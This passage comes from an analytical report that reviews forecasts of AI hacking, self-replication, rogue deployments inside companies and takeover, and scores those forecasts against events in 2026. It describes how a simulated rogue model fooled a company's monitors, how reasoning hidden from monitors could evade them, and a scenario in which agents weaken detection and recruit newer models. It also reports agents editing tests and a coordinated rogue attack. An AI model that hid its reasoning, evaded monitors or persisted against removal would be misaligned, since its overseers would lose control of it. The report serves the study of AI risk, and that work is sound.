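Opus 4 already broke in every time, so the improvement came entirely from producing a working copy more often after breaking in. Opus 4.6 broke in during 35 of 36 runs and produced a working copy in 29 of those 35, or 83 per cent. If a better-defended machine cut the model's chance of breaking in to 5 per cent, the overall success rate would fall from 81 to about 4 per cent. A forecast for such machines needs data on how the rate of breaking into them is changing, which these results do not include.

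Hacking tests show rapid progress against harder targets. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all of the AI Security Institute's tests on a hardened network, and GPT-6.2 Astra later passed all 12. Nobody has run the same test of survival against active opponents on successive generations of models, so forecasts about survival depend mostly on judgement.

Past forecasts suggest that experts can underestimate AI's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts in a survey with the year's results. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, forecasters expected a score of 40 per cent and the best model reached 40.7. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, they expected 62 per cent and the result was 82. Cybench was the one clear miss, but one benchmark in one year is weak evidence of a lasting bias.

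### Forecasts made in 2026

In May 2026, METR said it expected rogue deployments inside AI companies to become substantially more robust "in the coming months". It based this on how rapidly models' abilities were advancing and gave no figure.

An exercise at Anthropic shows one way models could gain these capabilities. A METR researcher spent several weeks there playing a rogue model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But METR concluded that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning. Current models would therefore find it very hard to do the same. It would be easier for models that could plan without writing anything down, or whose written reasoning misled the monitors.

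At the end of August, after helping to investigate the Hugging Face attack, Ajeya Cotra made a more specific forecast that agents would probably be capable of a covert, persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company in six months, by the end of February 2027. Cotra also wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That percentage describes a distance rather than a probability, and there is no scale to check it against.

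A takeover would need several more steps. In Cotra's scenario, the rogue agents recruit newer and more capable models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. Meanwhile, the company hands more of its work to AI until the agents control how it develops future models.

Cotra's case is partly an extrapolation from two points. In the typical earlier incident, a single agent edited a test or looked at an answer file. In July, more than 1,000 agents cooperated on projects that outlasted any one agent's run. Cotra argues that another jump of that size could make agents try very hard to keep a hidden deployment going. But some of the jump may be due to the conditions in July instead of six months of general progress, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards and most of the attacking agents ran on a research model whose training had emphasised persistence and collaboration. The earlier point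 may also be too low, since it includes only cases that became public.

In October, Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic projected that models with 30 billion weights or fewer would match GLM-5.2 on Anthropic's simplified replication test by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. Small models that could spread on their own might follow soon afterwards.

Large open-weight models have been catching up quickly with closed ones. The four-month lag that AISI found on short hacking tasks was down from between six and ten months in 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, rated GLM-5.2 as similar in hacking ability to Opus 4.6 and similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which came out two months before Opus 4.6. These comparisons support the idea that a lead in hacking does not last long. But they measure how fast a large open-weight model followed closed ones, and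 Zhou and Freeman's forecast depends on how fast small models follow large ones.

State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a prediction that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed model.

### How the forecasts have done so far

| Forecast | What it concerns | Due | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024: ASL-3 | Misuse, including hacking | End of 2025 | Reached in May 2025, mainly because of weapons risks |
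| Amodei, 2024: ASL-4 | Nearly able to replicate and survive | End of 2028 | Not yet due; replication shown in easy conditions |
| METR, May 2026 | Survival inside a company | "Coming months" | Some support, but unsettled |
| Cotra, August 2026 | Survival inside a company | End of February 2027 | Not yet due |
| Zhou and Freeman, October 2026 | Replication by small models | End of December 2026 | Not yet due |
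| State of AI Report, 2026 | Attack that steals weights | 2027 | Not yet due |

None of these forecasts gave a date for an unaided attack on a real company, which was the first of the three abilities to appear outside a laboratory. Amodei's ASL-3 forecast came closest, and a model did reach that level on time. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic put at that level, but largely because it might help people to produce nuclear or biological weapons. Anthropic also decides which level a model belongs to, so Amodei's own company determined whether his forecast came true.

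Another of Amodei's forecasts in the Klein interview bears more directly on attacks. Agents would need to carry out chains of 20 or 30 actions reliably, and he guessed that this would take 3 to 24 months. Almost exactly 24 months later, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack on a company network, though in only 3 of 10 attempts. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. Anthropic's own incidents that summer are weaker evidence. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models had internet access because of a configuration mistake, not because they had exploited an unknown flaw.

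Models met a loose standard for self-replication early but have not fully met a strict one. In the Fudan experiment of December 2024, just before Amodei's window for ASL-4 opened, models copied themselves within an environment they could already reach. Palisade's agents had to break into their targets first, but those targets were weak. No experiment has shown one of the strongest closed models copying its own weights.

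Zhou and Freeman's deadline is only weeks away, but a result could be hard to interpret. GLM-5.2 succeeded in four of five trials. A small model that succeeded half the time would still have a 19 per cent chance of succeeding in at least four of five, so an apparent match could be luck. Even a real match would show only that small models can replicate with some of the security steps removed.

The events of July give some support to METR's forecast about survival inside a company. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that the public evidence is consistent with OpenAI's agents having set up lasting rogue deployments, or even taken their own weights. Patel doubts that they did, because "we'd see the fires from space by now". This is reassuring only about agents that would quickly do visible damage, since a group trying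 to last would have reason to do as little as possible. METR's repeat assessment, tentatively planned for late 2026, would test the forecast better because it would examine the companies' newest models in the same way as before.

Forecasts about models surviving outside a company have the least evidence to be judged against. Anthropic said in October that it had not yet found a self-replicating program completely out of human control, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic警告：小型AI模型数月内或实现自我复制，能推理、难关停* (2026). The period covered by Amodei's forecast has two more years to run. It may end without a formal judgement of whether he was right, since Anthropic has moved its notes on the old safety levels to an appendix of its policy.

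In a later interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as expected, give or take "a year or two". The comment was about models' progress from the level of a school student to that of a professional, and did not mention replication.

Such forecasts would be easier to judge if they gave probabilities. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes forecasts in five areas, including maths and video games. In each area, the writer named one task that AI had about an 80 per cent chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20 per cent chance. A similar pair for survival might be running for a week and running for a year while people try to remove the model's copies.

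### Why survival might take longer

Defenders are also getting better tools. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* argues that AI agents will be essential to defend against attacks by other agents, although defenders must keep their own agents within bounds. Recorded Future is a security company, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but an AI-assisted system did detect the intruders at Hugging Face. Better defences are a bigger obstacle to a rogue AI population's survival than to an attack, because the population has to keep up with its opponents for as long as it exists, while an attacker can fail many times and needs to succeed only once.

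Models also tend to achieve something once long before they can do it reliably. Amodei made this point to Klein, saying that each action in a long task might have to succeed about 99.9 per cent of the time. Survival is harder still because the task never ends. An agent with a 95 per cent chance of getting through each week without a fatal mistake would have only a 7 per cent chance of lasting a year:

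$$0.95^{52} \approx 0.07$$

Copying could make up for this, but only if the agents produced new copies faster than they lost old ones.

The main reply is that progress in the skills involved has already been faster than expected. The forecasters in the survey that Epoch AI examined underestimated the best hacking score by 20 points. Air and colleagues saw GPT-5.4 succeed in a third of the runs it did not refuse, four months after the release of a model that had never succeeded. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of a long delay that rest only on a feeling that survival is difficult.

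It is a weaker reason to move the dates in the table earlier. Both results come from fixed tests, which do not get harder as models improve, whereas people trying to remove a rogue population can change their methods in response.
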